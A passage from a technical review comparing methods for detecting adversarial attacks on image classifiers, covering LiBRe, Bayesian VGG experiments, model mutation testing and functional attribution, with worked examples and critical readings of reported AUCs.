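Training handles images in batches. The simplest method would pick one copy for the whole batch, but the gradient for the shared layers would then depend heavily on which copy that was. LiBRe picks a copy for each image instead and maximises

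L* = (1/|B|) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w_b⁽ᶜⁱ⁾, w_s⁽⁰⁾),

where |B| is the number of images in the batch and cᵢ is the copy chosen for image i. Suppose the choice of copy contributes a variance of 1 to the gradient of some shared weight. With one copy for the whole batch, all of that variance remains. With separate choices for 256 images, it falls to 1/256.

Deng and colleagues assigned images to the 20 copies at random, so each copy learned from a different selection. They decided against averaging over all 20 copies for every image because the copies might then have changed in similar ways and stayed alike.

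### The score

LiBRe records the output z of the copied block for each of T draws and computes

U(x) = [ Σ ‖z⁽ᵗ⁾‖² − T ‖z̄‖² ] / (T − 1),

where z̄ is the average of the T outputs. This is the variance of each hidden value across the draws, summed over all the values. An operator flags images with a high U.

If an image's two hidden values are (0, 2) in one draw and (2, 0) in the other, both vectors have a squared length of 4. Their average is (1, 1), with a squared length of 2, so U = (4 + 4 − 2 × 2) / 1 = 4. If both draws give (0, 2), the average is also (0, 2) and U = 4 + 4 − 2 × 4 = 0. BATER would give the same score in both cases.

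Because the score doesn't use class probabilities, it also works for tasks without a fixed list of classes. In face recognition, for example, the system has to compare people who were not in its training data.

### Teaching the copies to disagree

Deng and colleagues did not expect Bayesian training alone to give reliable warnings of an attack. They therefore added a second training term. For each training image, they add random noise to the pixels, run the noisy image through two different copies and maximise

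R = average of min( ‖z̃⁽¹⁾ − z̃⁽²⁾‖², γ ),

where z̃⁽¹⁾ and z̃⁽²⁾ are the two outputs. This pushes the outputs apart until their squared distance reaches the cap γ. On ImageNet, γ is 0.5. A noisy image with a squared distance of 0.3 still contributes to training, while one at 0.7 has no further effect. The full objective is L* + αR, plus weight decay, where α sets the importance of the noise term.

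All the copies start out identical, so the gradient of the squared distance is zero and the noise term cannot separate them by itself. The random assignment of images must first create differences, which the noise term can then enlarge.

A high score on a perturbed image is therefore partly a result of training. Bayes' rule does not require predictions to vary across the posterior when a photograph is slightly noisy but its label is still obvious. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the term moves their posterior slightly away from the true one. The term has a large effect on detection, and the size of the shift is hard to check because nobody can compute the true posterior.

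The response trained on random noise also has to carry over to attacks. Random noise almost never resembles an attack, even though, as Deng and colleagues point out, the noise range includes every change an attacker could make within the same limit. In the single-neuron example from the first section, an attack with a limit of 8/255 moved the sum by 4.8. Uniform noise with the same limit would typically move it by about 0.05, because most of the small changes cancel out.

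### Results on ImageNet

The attacks on ImageNet had a perturbation limit of 16/255, and the multi-step attacks took 20 steps. Attacks on the random networks targeted the average prediction over 20 draws of the weights, which is the appropriate target. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient.

Deng and colleagues ran two of the comparison detectors, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality, on the original ordinary network. They trained these detectors separately on examples of each attack, an advantage LiBRe didn't have. The other comparisons used Bayesian networks with the same variance score as LiBRe. One used dropout, and two started from the same trained network as LiBRe and used an independent Gaussian for each weight, one in all layers and the other in only the last few. The table gives AUCs, including for versions with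 a changed training procedure.

| Detector | FGSM | C&W | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, ordinary network | 0.639 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, ordinary network | 0.846 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.762 |
| Dropout | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 |
| Gaussian weights, all layers | 0.102 | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.298 |
| Gaussian weights, last layers | 0.029 | 0.738 | 0.943 | 0.021 |
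| Gaussian weights, all layers, with noise term | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Gaussian weights, last layers, with noise term | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| LiBRe with one copy per batch | 0.433 | 0.820 | 0.887 | 0.247 |
| LiBRe | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Nearly every method detects PGD attacks, including kernel density on the ordinary network, so random weights weren't needed there. LiBRe's advantage comes from FGSM and DIM, where the Gaussian networks without the noise term did much worse than guessing. Under those two attacks, the networks' hidden values usually varied less for attacked images than for natural ones. Under PGD they varied more, so flagging images with low variation instead would not help.

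Adding the noise term to the network with Gaussian weights in its last layers raised its AUC under FGSM from 0.029 to 0.990, and replacing the Gaussians with LiBRe's 20 copies raised it to 1.000. The AUCs of the two versions with the noise term differ most under C&W, by 0.064. Most of the improvement over ordinary Bayesian training thus comes from making the network react to noise rather than from a better posterior. Deng and colleagues don't report results for LiBRe without the noise term, so the term's exact contribution to the final detector is unknown.

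But the noise term is not always enough. The version of LiBRe with one copy per batch apparently kept it but still did worse than guessing under FGSM and DIM.

Another test used adversarial images made to attack a different network, an ordinary ResNet-152, so all the Bayesian networks received the same images. This removes one of the problems in BATER's comparison. LiBRe's AUCs were between 0.982 and 1.000, compared with 0.605 to 0.723 for dropout and 0.018 to 0.510 for the two Gaussian networks. Deng and colleagues left the two ordinary-network detectors out of this test, so it cannot show whether random weights are better than fixed ones.

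### Hidden values against class probabilities

Deng and colleagues also replaced the variance of the hidden values with the variance of the class probabilities. The dropout network offers the best comparison, because nobody had trained its hidden values to react to noise. Its AUC under PGD was 1.000 with the hidden values and 0.049 with the class probabilities, compared with 0.980 and 0.013 under C&W.

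This is good evidence that the draws can disagree in a hidden layer even when they agree on the wrong label. But the class probabilities did better under FGSM, with an AUC of 0.759 against 0.607, and the result was similar under DIM. Flagging images with unusually *small* output variance would also have worked well under PGD and C&W, with AUCs of 0.951 and 0.987.

### Faces, objects and cost

For face recognition, Deng and colleagues trained networks with three loss functions and tested nine attacks. LiBRe's AUC was at least 0.998 in all 27 combinations. Dropout did equally well against most iterative attacks, but its AUC fell as low as 0.660 against the others. The network with Gaussian weights in its last layers again failed under FGSM and DIM, with AUCs between 0.000 and 0.155.

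They also applied LiBRe to YOLOv5, a network that locates and labels objects in photographs, by copying the three modules that produce its final features. The AUC was between 0.936 and 0.972 for four attacks. They gave no results for other detectors on this task.

Normal performance changed little. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.19%, against 76.13% for the original network. In the face tests, accuracy rose or fell by at most about 0.35 percentage points. The change was slightly larger in object detection, where mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for that task, fell from 0.559 to 0.545.

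Fine-tuning took six passes through the ImageNet training data. Processing 32 images with 20 draws took 0.061 seconds, compared with 0.035 for one pass through the ordinary network. The two networks with random weights throughout took 0.78 and 2.12 seconds. Storage increases more than running time. The last residual block of a ResNet-50 has about 4.5 million weights, so 19 extra copies add about 85 million to a network that began with about 26 million. Deng and colleagues suggest letting the copies share some weights in future versions.

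### When the attacker also targets the score

In the results above, the attacker ignores the detector. In an appendix, Deng and colleagues repeated the ten ImageNet attacks with an added term that lowers the uncertainty score. The AUC fell to between 0.04 and 0.25 for seven of them, including 0.22 for PGD and 0.04 for C&W. It stayed above 0.96 for DIM and both one-step attacks.

The LiBRe paper concludes that an attacker with full knowledge of LiBRe would probably defeat it. It recommends keeping the detector secret and suggests, without testing the idea, that training the detector on attacked images might help. LiBRe detected SPSA attacks with an AUC of 0.969. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone, and in this test it was not designed to lower LiBRe's detection score.

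### Tests by other groups

Deng and colleagues tested only attacks with a limit of 16/255, and on ImageNet they trained the copies on noise with limits between 8/255 and 32/255. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025) reports weaker results with a limit of 4/255. On 100 ImageNet classes, LiBRe's AUC was between 0.857 and 0.955 for eight attacks. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which needs no random weights, did better on six of them. LiBRe was far better than that method at detecting faces with adversarial stickers, glasses or masks. But against one digital attack on face recognition, its AUC was 0.53, which is close to guessing.

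The new detector in that paper had AUCs between 0.986 and 0.994 against the same eight ImageNet attacks. It is an ordinary network trained to separate natural images from images with artificial attack-like noise. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) uses a similar idea and reports AUCs above 0.98 on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 5/255. A network can evidently learn to recognise perturbations without a distribution over its weights. Neither detector is a direct control for LiBRe, because both use more realistic noise than LiBRe does, but they make it harder to attribute LiBRe's success to Bayesian inference.

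A detector trained to react to noise may also raise false alarms on harmless noisy photographs. The natural images in LiBRe's evaluation had no added noise. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) tested LiBRe with both clean images and images with noise as strong as the attacks, counting both as harmless. LiBRe's AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and never exceeded 0.74 under PGD. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which compares hidden values with a Gaussian fitted to each class, stayed above 0.95 under PGD.

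False alarms on noisy images could produce figures like these. If half of the harmless images were noisy and always scored higher than the attacked images, the AUC would be 0.5 even if LiBRe separated every clean image from every attack. However, Long and colleagues also included noisy images on MNIST, where LiBRe scored between 0.94 and 0.997 and had the best average of the six existing detectors they tested. They do not give separate results for clean and noisy images, so we cannot tell whether false alarms on noise explain the figures.

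Poorly tuned settings are another possible cause. Deng and colleagues used a weight α of 1 for ImageNet, 100 for faces and 0.02 for object detection, so values that suit one task may fail on another. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) also found uneven results on CIFAR-10, where LiBRe's detection accuracy ranged from 57% to 91% depending on the attack. Its worst-case accuracy was the lowest of the five detectors compared.

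## Last-layer against full randomness: the 2025 VGG experiments

LiBRe has random weights only near the output, while BATER's network has them in every layer. Ávila Moreno and colleagues directly compared two similar designs, one with random weights only in the last layer and one with random weights throughout. For both, they followed BATER's approach and measured distances between layer distributions.

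For ordinary classification, making the whole network random seems to help little. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, found no systematic benefit across eight datasets and four ways of approximating the posterior. With an independent Gaussian for each random weight, a fully random network classified 94.69% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.60% for a network with only a random output layer and 95.61% for an ordinary one. Full randomness could still help detection from hidden layers, because randomizing only the last layer leaves every earlier value the same on each pass of an input.

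### Networks, attacks and distances

Ávila Moreno and colleagues trained VGG16 and the deeper VGG19 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothes in ten classes. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they built an ordinary network, networks with random weights only in the last layer, and networks with random weights throughout. They built both Bayesian designs in two versions, one with an independent Gaussian for each weight and one with a more flexible posterior.

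The team set aside 20% of the images for testing. They used 80% of these to build a reference distribution for each class and the rest as test images, each in a natural and an attacked copy. They reduced each layer's values to 32 components with PCA, then measured how far each copy was from the reference, both at the output layer (the logits) and in the convolutional layers, whose values they combined.

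The experiments used the Wasserstein distance and the energy distance. The energy distance starts from twice the average difference between a value from one distribution and a value from the other. It then subtracts the average difference between two values within each distribution.

The attacks were PGD, with limits of 0.15 and 0.3, and C&W, with learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01. The C&W gaps were similar at both learning rates, and Ávila Moreno and colleagues concluded that the gaps don't depend on the attack's amplitude. But a learning rate only sets the size of each step and doesn't limit the total change to the image, so this test provides little evidence about amplitude.

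Unlike BATER, the method doesn't require choosing layers or fitting a regression, so the team tuned nothing on attacked images. They also didn't calculate an AUC or error rate. Their tables give the distance of the attacked images from the reference minus the distance of the natural ones. How useful this gap is to a detector again depends on how much the scores vary between images. If the scores of single images were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, a gap of 3.86 would give an AUC of only 0.61. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.85 would give an AUC above 0.99.

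The paper also doesn't report the networks' accuracy or how often the attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues excluded attacked images that the network still classified correctly. If the team behind this paper kept them, a small gap could simply mean that the attack often failed.

### Multiplicative normalizing flows

Independent Gaussians cannot represent weights that rise and fall together. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, added this ability by drawing a random number zᵢ for each input i of a layer and then drawing the weights from

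wᵢⱼ ~ N( zᵢ μᵢⱼ , σᵢⱼ² ).

All the weights attached to input i share the same zᵢ. Suppose zᵢ is either 0.5 or 1.5, and two of these weights have means of 2 and 4 and little noise of their own. Some draws then give weights near 1 and 2, and others give weights near 3 and 6, but no draw gives weights near 1 and 6. The network obtains z by passing Gaussian noise through a chain of learned, invertible functions (the "flow"), which can turn a single bell curve into a distribution with several peaks. The training objective is looser as a result, because the density of the resulting weights cannot be written down directly.

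Louizos and Welling also attacked their networks with FGSM. On MNIST, accuracy fell almost immediately to near chance, but the entropy of the predictions rose almost to its maximum, which at least gave a warning that something was wrong. On five classes of CIFAR-10, every method they tested remained overconfident. These results therefore support using flows as a warning system only for simple images and a one-step attack.

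### Large gaps at the output layer

The table shows the Wasserstein gaps on MNIST under the stronger PGD attack.

| Random weights | Output, VGG16 | Output, VGG19 | Convolutional layers, VGG16 | Convolutional layers, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, simple Gaussian | 0.01 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| All layers, simple Gaussian | 3.86 | 4.70 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| Last layer, flows | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
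| All layers, flows | 1.69 | 2.08 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

At the output layer, the fully random networks have larger gaps. The most striking contrast, 3.86 against 0.01, is also the least trustworthy. The network with the 0.01 gap had a gap of 0.73 under the weaker PGD attack, and in every other usable row of the study the gap grows when the PGD limit doubles. The paper also lists the same pair of distances for this network under C&W, so the 0.01 may be a copying error. On VGG19, the contrast is still considerable, at 4.70 against 1.66.

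Across the study, the fully random network has a larger output gap than the last-layer network with the same type of posterior in 24 of 30 cases. This count omits the PGD results of one Fashion-MNIST network because their columns appear to be misaligned. All six exceptions involve flows and the C&W attack.

However, the ranking can depend on which distance is used. Under the weaker PGD attack on MNIST with VGG16, the Wasserstein gap is 1.66 for the fully random network with flows and 0.26 for its last-layer counterpart. The energy gaps are 0.06 and 0.09, which reverses the ranking. A few extreme values could cause this, since they affect the Wasserstein distance more than the energy distance, but another misprint could also explain it.

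### No figures for the ordinary networks

Ávila Moreno and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks detect attacks better than ordinary ones, but none of their tables includes an ordinary network. Their evidence for this comparison is a set of plots for a single MNIST class, the digit 3, under PGD with a limit of 0.1, which is weaker than either setting in the tables. Li and colleagues reported AUCs for both kinds of network.

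The attacked images have wider distributions in the Bayesian networks, but with simple Gaussian weights only the fully random network shows this clearly. The team collected more samples from the fully random networks, so part of the difference in the plots could come from the extra forward passes. The paper doesn't give the number of passes for any network.

### Fixed convolutional weights as an unintended control

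The last-layer networks partly fill this gap. Their convolutional layers have fixed weights, so the convolutional columns in the table compare random weights with fixed ones under the same distance measure. These networks still differ from an ordinary network, because their last layer was random both during training and under attack.

On MNIST with VGG16 and simple Gaussian weights, the gap is 1.20 with fixed convolutional weights and 0.85 with random ones. Over the whole study, fixed weights have the larger gap in 18 of 30 comparisons:

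| Posterior and attack | Larger gap with fixed convolutional weights | Larger gap with random convolutional weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Gaussian, C&W | 0 | 8 |
| Simple Gaussian, PGD | 3 | 3 |
| Flows, C&W | 8 | 0 |
| Flows, PGD | 7 | 1 |

Random weights did not always separate attacked images better, since the column for fixed weights contains some nonzero entries. The presence of noise alone does not easily explain why the two posteriors gave opposite results under C&W. Sharma and colleagues point out that making every weight in a layer random can destroy information about the layer's input. This may have happened in the networks with flows, but there is a simpler possible explanation.

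The team didn't normalise the distances between networks, so the gaps also depend on the scale of the hidden values, as they could in BATER's automobile histograms. The last-layer networks suggest how much this could matter. On MNIST with VGG19, the convolutional gap is 1.56 for the network with simple Gaussian weights and 0.16 for the one with flows. Both have fixed convolutional weights, so this nearly tenfold difference must come from the scale of the values, training or the attacked images, rather than from noise in those layers.

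Most of the differences between random and fixed convolutional weights are smaller than that, so the results don't show that fixed weights are better either. Dividing each gap by the spread of the natural images' scores would have made the networks much easier to compare.

Ávila Moreno and colleagues report results in which full randomness has a consistent advantage only at the output layer, although they credit the strong performance of fully random networks to the hidden layers. Noise from the earlier layers may still cause this advantage, since it accumulates on its way to the output, but in that case a detector doesn't need to examine the hidden layers.

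### Flexible posteriors and deeper networks

The more flexible posterior, which uses flows, was one of the study's main innovations, but in fully random networks it gave a larger gap than simple Gaussian weights in only 3 of 28 comparisons, and usually a smaller one. In the last-layer networks, flows gave the larger output gap in 13 of 16 comparisons. These counts have the same problem of scale, but they don't support the idea that a better posterior approximation generally helps detection.

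Ávila Moreno and colleagues also report that larger architectures are more robust. For fully random networks with flows, the output gap was larger on VGG19 than on VGG16 in just one of eight settings.

They end by recommending hybrid networks, with a few random layers and the rest fixed, as a compromise between detection and computation. This is reasonable given how well fixed convolutional layers did in their tables. They contrast these hybrids with earlier detectors they call fully Bayesian, but wrongly include LiBRe, which is itself a hybrid.

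### Cauchy and Gumbel priors

The usual prior for each weight is a Gaussian, which makes very large weights extremely unlikely. A Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails. A standard Cauchy variable is larger than 10 in absolute value about 6% of the time, while a standard Gaussian one practically never is. A Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on one side.

Ávila Moreno and colleagues tried both priors in the networks with flows, on MNIST with VGG16 and C&W attacks. These are the Wasserstein gaps at the lower learning rate:

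| Prior | Output, random last layer | Output, all layers random | Convolutional layers, random last layer | Convolutional layers, all layers random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 1.93 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Cauchy | 2.82 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gumbel | 1.88 | 2.14 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The Cauchy prior doubled the output gap when only the last layer was random, but made little difference to it when all layers were random. In the convolutional layers of the fully random network, it raised the gap from 0.14 to 0.57. That only matches the gap in the networks with fixed convolutional weights, and is well below the 1.61 of the fully random network with simple Gaussian weights.

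The team consider their results consistent with *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021), but they match only partly. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors improved classification in fully connected networks, while Gaussian priors did better on almost every measure in convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The improvement in VGG16's last layer, which is fully connected, fits this pattern, but the improvement in its convolutional layers does not.

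A single dataset is also a weak basis for choosing a prior. In *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, Silvestro and Andermann (2020) found that the prior strongly affected whether a network recognised unfamiliar inputs, but that the best prior was different for each dataset they tried.

### Calibration did not track detection

A network is well calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Among images with an uncertainty of 0.2, for instance, it should misclassify about 20%. The expected uncertainty calibration error, introduced in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference* (2019), groups n images into bins by their uncertainty and computes

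UCE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × | error rate in bin m − average uncertainty in bin m |.

If 80 images have an uncertainty of 0.1 and an error rate of 0.05, and 20 have an uncertainty of 0.6 and an error rate of 0.4, the UCE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Ávila Moreno and colleagues found no link between low calibration error and large gaps. On MNIST with VGG16, the fully random network with simple Gaussian weights had the lowest error, 0.19, and the largest output gap under PGD. But the last-layer network with a Cauchy prior had the highest error, 0.94, and the largest output gap under C&W. On Fashion-MNIST with VGG19, the best-calibrated network had the smallest convolutional gaps, none above 0.50.

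The calibration figures also have problems. Some are as high as 5.21, but the UCE cannot exceed 1, so they are probably percentages. If so, every MNIST network was within one percentage point of perfect calibration, including the Cauchy network that the team call uncalibrated. One table gives errors of 0.22 and 0.49 for two networks with flows, while another gives 0.40 for both, although the distances listed beside the errors are identical. The team also describe flows as well calibrated, but flows had a lower error than simple Gaussian weights in only four of eight pairings.

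With so few networks and gaps on different scales, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. But there is no strong reason to expect one, because calibration depends on the final class probabilities, while the gaps come from values the network computes before it turns them into probabilities.

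## Hidden-layer detection without a Bayesian posterior

Sampling from a posterior is one way to choose random weights. An engineer can also randomly alter a trained network's weights and check whether its predictions change. If that detects attacks about as well as Bayesian noise does, the posterior contributes little to detection.

### Model mutation testing

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, took this idea from software engineering, where programmers put small errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them. They made hundreds of slightly altered copies, or mutants, of an ordinary network f and calculated an image's label change rate:

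ς(x) = (number of mutants that give x a different label than f does) / (number of mutants).

They altered the networks in four ways:

- Gaussian fuzzing replaces some weights with random draws from a Gaussian that has the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights.
- Weight shuffling reorders the weights of some neurons.
- Neuron switching swaps the weights of neurons in the same layer.
- Activation inversion multiplies the weights of some neurons by −1.

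They discarded any mutant with less than 90% of the original network's accuracy. This filter is a crude substitute for the likelihood in Bayesian training, because it rules out weights that fit the data badly. Otherwise, important weights get the same noise as unimportant ones.

The table gives the average label change rates for 500 mutants made by activation inversion, with 5% of the neurons inverted on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an input that moves it into another class.

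| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, correctly classified | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Natural, misclassified | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| FGSM aimed at a substitute network | 54.0% | 21.7% |
| C&W | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| JSMA | 59.1% | 47.8% |

Every attack raised the rate well above that of correctly classified images. Ordinary misclassified images, which Wang and colleagues count as adversarial, also had a rate well above it. Their detector therefore responds to fragile predictions in general, whether or not anyone tampered with the image.

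### When to stop adding mutants

Running 500 mutants on every image would be slow, so the detector adds one mutant at a time and stops once the evidence is clear. After n mutants, z of which changed the label, it computes

R = p₁ᶻ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / [ p₀ᶻ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ ],

where p₀ is slightly above a threshold rate and p₁ slightly below it. A small R favours "adversarial" and a large R favours "natural". With both error limits at 5%, the detector stops when R falls to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 or rises to 0.95/0.05 = 19.

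In the MNIST setting above, the threshold is 4.41%, the upper end of the confidence interval for natural images, so p₀ is 4.85% and p₁ is 3.97%. Each label change multiplies R by 0.818, and each unchanged label multiplies it by 1.009. If an image's label changes with every second mutant, R reaches the lower limit after 32 mutants. If the label never changes, R reaches the upper limit after 320 mutants.

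With activation inversion, the detector caught 96.4% of adversarial images on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, using 74 and 86 mutants on average. These figures include the natural mistakes. But it raised false alarms on 10.3% of correctly classified images on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. The 5% error limits don't prevent this, because they only concern whether an image's label change rate is above the threshold, and many harmless images have rates above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

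On CIFAR-10, activation inversion had AUCs of 0.896 for FGSM, 0.926 for C&W and 0.974 for DeepFool. Gaussian fuzzing, the method closest to a Gaussian posterior, had AUCs of 0.878, 0.921 and 0.979 for the same attacks. Neuron switching did worse, with 0.756 for FGSM. Weight noise that isn't fitted to the data can evidently detect many attacks, although the kind of noise matters.

Wang and colleagues also list AUCs for the detector by Feinman and colleagues, which combines kernel density with dropout variance. The CIFAR-10 figures match those in Feinman and colleagues' paper, so the two detectors were probably tested on different networks, and the figures are weak evidence of which is better.

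### Distance from the decision boundary

A decision boundary is the set of images for which a network's top two labels tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that most attacked images lie just past it, because attackers try to change the image as little as possible. Altering the weights moves the boundary slightly, which can leave such an image on the other side.

Suppose weight noise shifts the predicted class's logit lead over the runner-up by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 1. A natural image with a lead of 2 then changes its label in 2.3% of draws. An attacked image just past the boundary, with a lead of 0.5, changes its label in 31%. If the attack continues until the lead is 3, the figure drops to 0.1%, and the image looks safer than the natural one. Feinman and colleagues saw this pattern with their two BIM attacks, where dropout uncertainty usually rose if the attack stopped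 early but rarely if it continued.

Wang and colleagues did not test an attack that continues past the boundary, such as PGD. Their results allow a weaker check, because DeepFool and C&W minimise the change to the image, while FGSM takes one step of fixed size and may overshoot the boundary. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool and C&W had higher label change rates than FGSM, as expected. On MNIST, C&W had the lowest rate of any attack, about half that of FGSM, even though FGSM changed every pixel by 35% of its range.

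The boundary explanation is incomplete because the label-change rate also depends on how much the mutations change the logits. In the example, if the noise had a standard deviation of 3 for some image, the label would still change in 16% of draws with a lead of 3. A large FGSM change may produce unusual hidden values that make the logits more sensitive to altered weights.

The attacks may also have depended on the original network's particular weights. With two classes and symmetric noise, an image cannot change label in more than half of the draws, however close it is to the boundary. JSMA images on MNIST changed label in 59% of mutants on average. Having ten classes could explain part of this, but most mutants may also not share the original network's mistake. An attacker could counter that by averaging the gradient over many mutants, just as the better attacks on Bayesian networks average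 it over weight draws. Wang and colleagues attacked only the original network, so their results may overstate how well weight noise detects adversarial inputs.

### Noise in the image

Altering the image instead of the network is an easier way to test distance in pixels. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each image and counted label changes. With the smallest alterations on MNIST, the label-change rate was 0.13% for natural images, 4.9% for FGSM and 10.4% for C&W. C&W now had the highest rate of the attacks, which fits the boundary explanation. On CIFAR-10, however, the rate was lower for C&W (54%) than for FGSM (62%).

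In the later comparison by Wang, Dong and colleagues, image noise had an AUC of 0.910 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, slightly above activation inversion's 0.896. For C&W, image noise had an AUC of 0.839 and activation inversion 0.926. Altering the weights can therefore improve detection of some attacks, but it isn't always better than image noise.

*Attack as Defense* (2021) measures closeness to the boundary more directly, by attacking each input and recording the effort needed. Inputs that are already adversarial should need less. Against most attacks, this worked better than several other detectors, including model mutation testing. Detectors based on boundary distance rely on natural images being far from the boundary, so this one did poorly on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, where the network was weak enough that natural images were easy to attack too.

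### Displacement of the last hidden layer

Counting label changes misses any movement that leaves the label intact. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that altering an image can change its label only if

lead of the predicted class ≤ √2 × length of the change in the logits.

If the predicted class leads by 2, the smallest change to the logits that closes the gap lowers its logit by 1 and raises the runner-up's by 1. This change has length √2 ≈ 1.41, and any shorter change leaves the label the same. The proof uses only the logits before and after the change, so it also applies when the weights are altered. An attack that increases the lead can therefore prevent label changes even if the hidden values move a lot.

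They tested this on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. They made six altered copies of each image, one each with a small rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression. They then measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how far the values in the last hidden layer moved. A third measure, the consistency score, averages label agreement with the stability of the network's confidence. The table shows AUCs for detecting PGD attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The detectors in the first four rows flag inputs with low confidence, agreement or consistency.

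| Score | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the unaltered input | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label agreement | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, Gaussian noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Displacement of the last hidden layer | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
| Mahalanobis distance, no altered copies | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |

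Displacement beat label agreement at every limit, so measuring hidden values helps even in a network with fixed weights. The Gaussian noise row supports the boundary explanation well, because attacked images become far more stable under noise than natural ones as the attack gets stronger. Blur and compression probably keep the full consistency score useful because, as Kalita and Singh suggest, smoothing an image partly undoes the attack.

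Some of these attacks were easy to detect by other means. At the largest limit, flagging unusually *high* confidence would have given an AUC of 0.977. At the smallest limit, that rule would have given only 0.630, while displacement still gave 0.914.

Kalita and Singh also tested four of the networks against an attacker who tried to keep the predictions stable under the six changes. With the strongest version of this attack, the AUC of the consistency score fell to 0.09 at a limit of 4/255 and 0.05 at 8/255. But only 6% and 9% of the attacks still changed the prediction, so these AUCs mostly describe failed attacks. With a milder version, 70% and 86% succeeded, and the AUC was 0.67 at both limits. They did not report how well displacement detected these attacks.

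### Functional attribution and its local posterior

Functional attribution starts from an ordinary trained network but does use a posterior. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, sample weights near the trained weights w* from

p(w) ∝ exp( −β L(w) ) × Gaussian( w ; mean w*, variance 1/γ ),

where L is the loss on a set of trusted natural images. The first factor favours weights that fit those images, and the second keeps the weights close to w*. With γ at 10,000, the Gaussian alone would give each weight a standard deviation of 0.01.

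They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2) [ (nβ/m) ∇L_B(w) + γ (w − w*) ] + √ε η.

Here L_B is the loss on a random batch of m of the n images, ε is the step size and η is standard Gaussian noise. Each step moves the weights towards a better fit, pulls them back towards w* and adds noise.

After every step they record the loss of each test image and of a separate set of trusted images, using the label that the original network predicted. If the network processes a test image normally, its loss should rise and fall with the losses of some of the trusted images. Suppose a trusted image has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 over three steps. A test image with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 has a correlation of 0. The second test image is the suspicious one, but a detector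 based on variance, like LiBRe, would get this case wrong because the second image's losses vary slightly less than the first's.

The AUCs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), 0.888 for the Square attack, which uses no gradients, and 0.880 for FGSM. The version that produced these results processes all the test images together and maps them according to their correlations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that anomalous inputs can resemble one another, which makes them easier to separate as a group. A single attacked image among normal traffic would not have that advantage, and they report no figures for attacks in that setting.

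Setting β to zero would remove the data from the sampling and leave plain Gaussian noise around w*. Comparing this noise with the posterior samples would show whether the posterior matters, but they did not report this test. They did vary β and γ when detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. All versions with γ above 1,000 did well across a wide range of β, so the exact balance between fitting the data and staying near w* does not seem critical for detecting backdoors.

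The method is therefore a Bayesian relative of BATER, but it does not measure hidden values. Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoided them because an attacker can make them look normal.

### What a single pass contains

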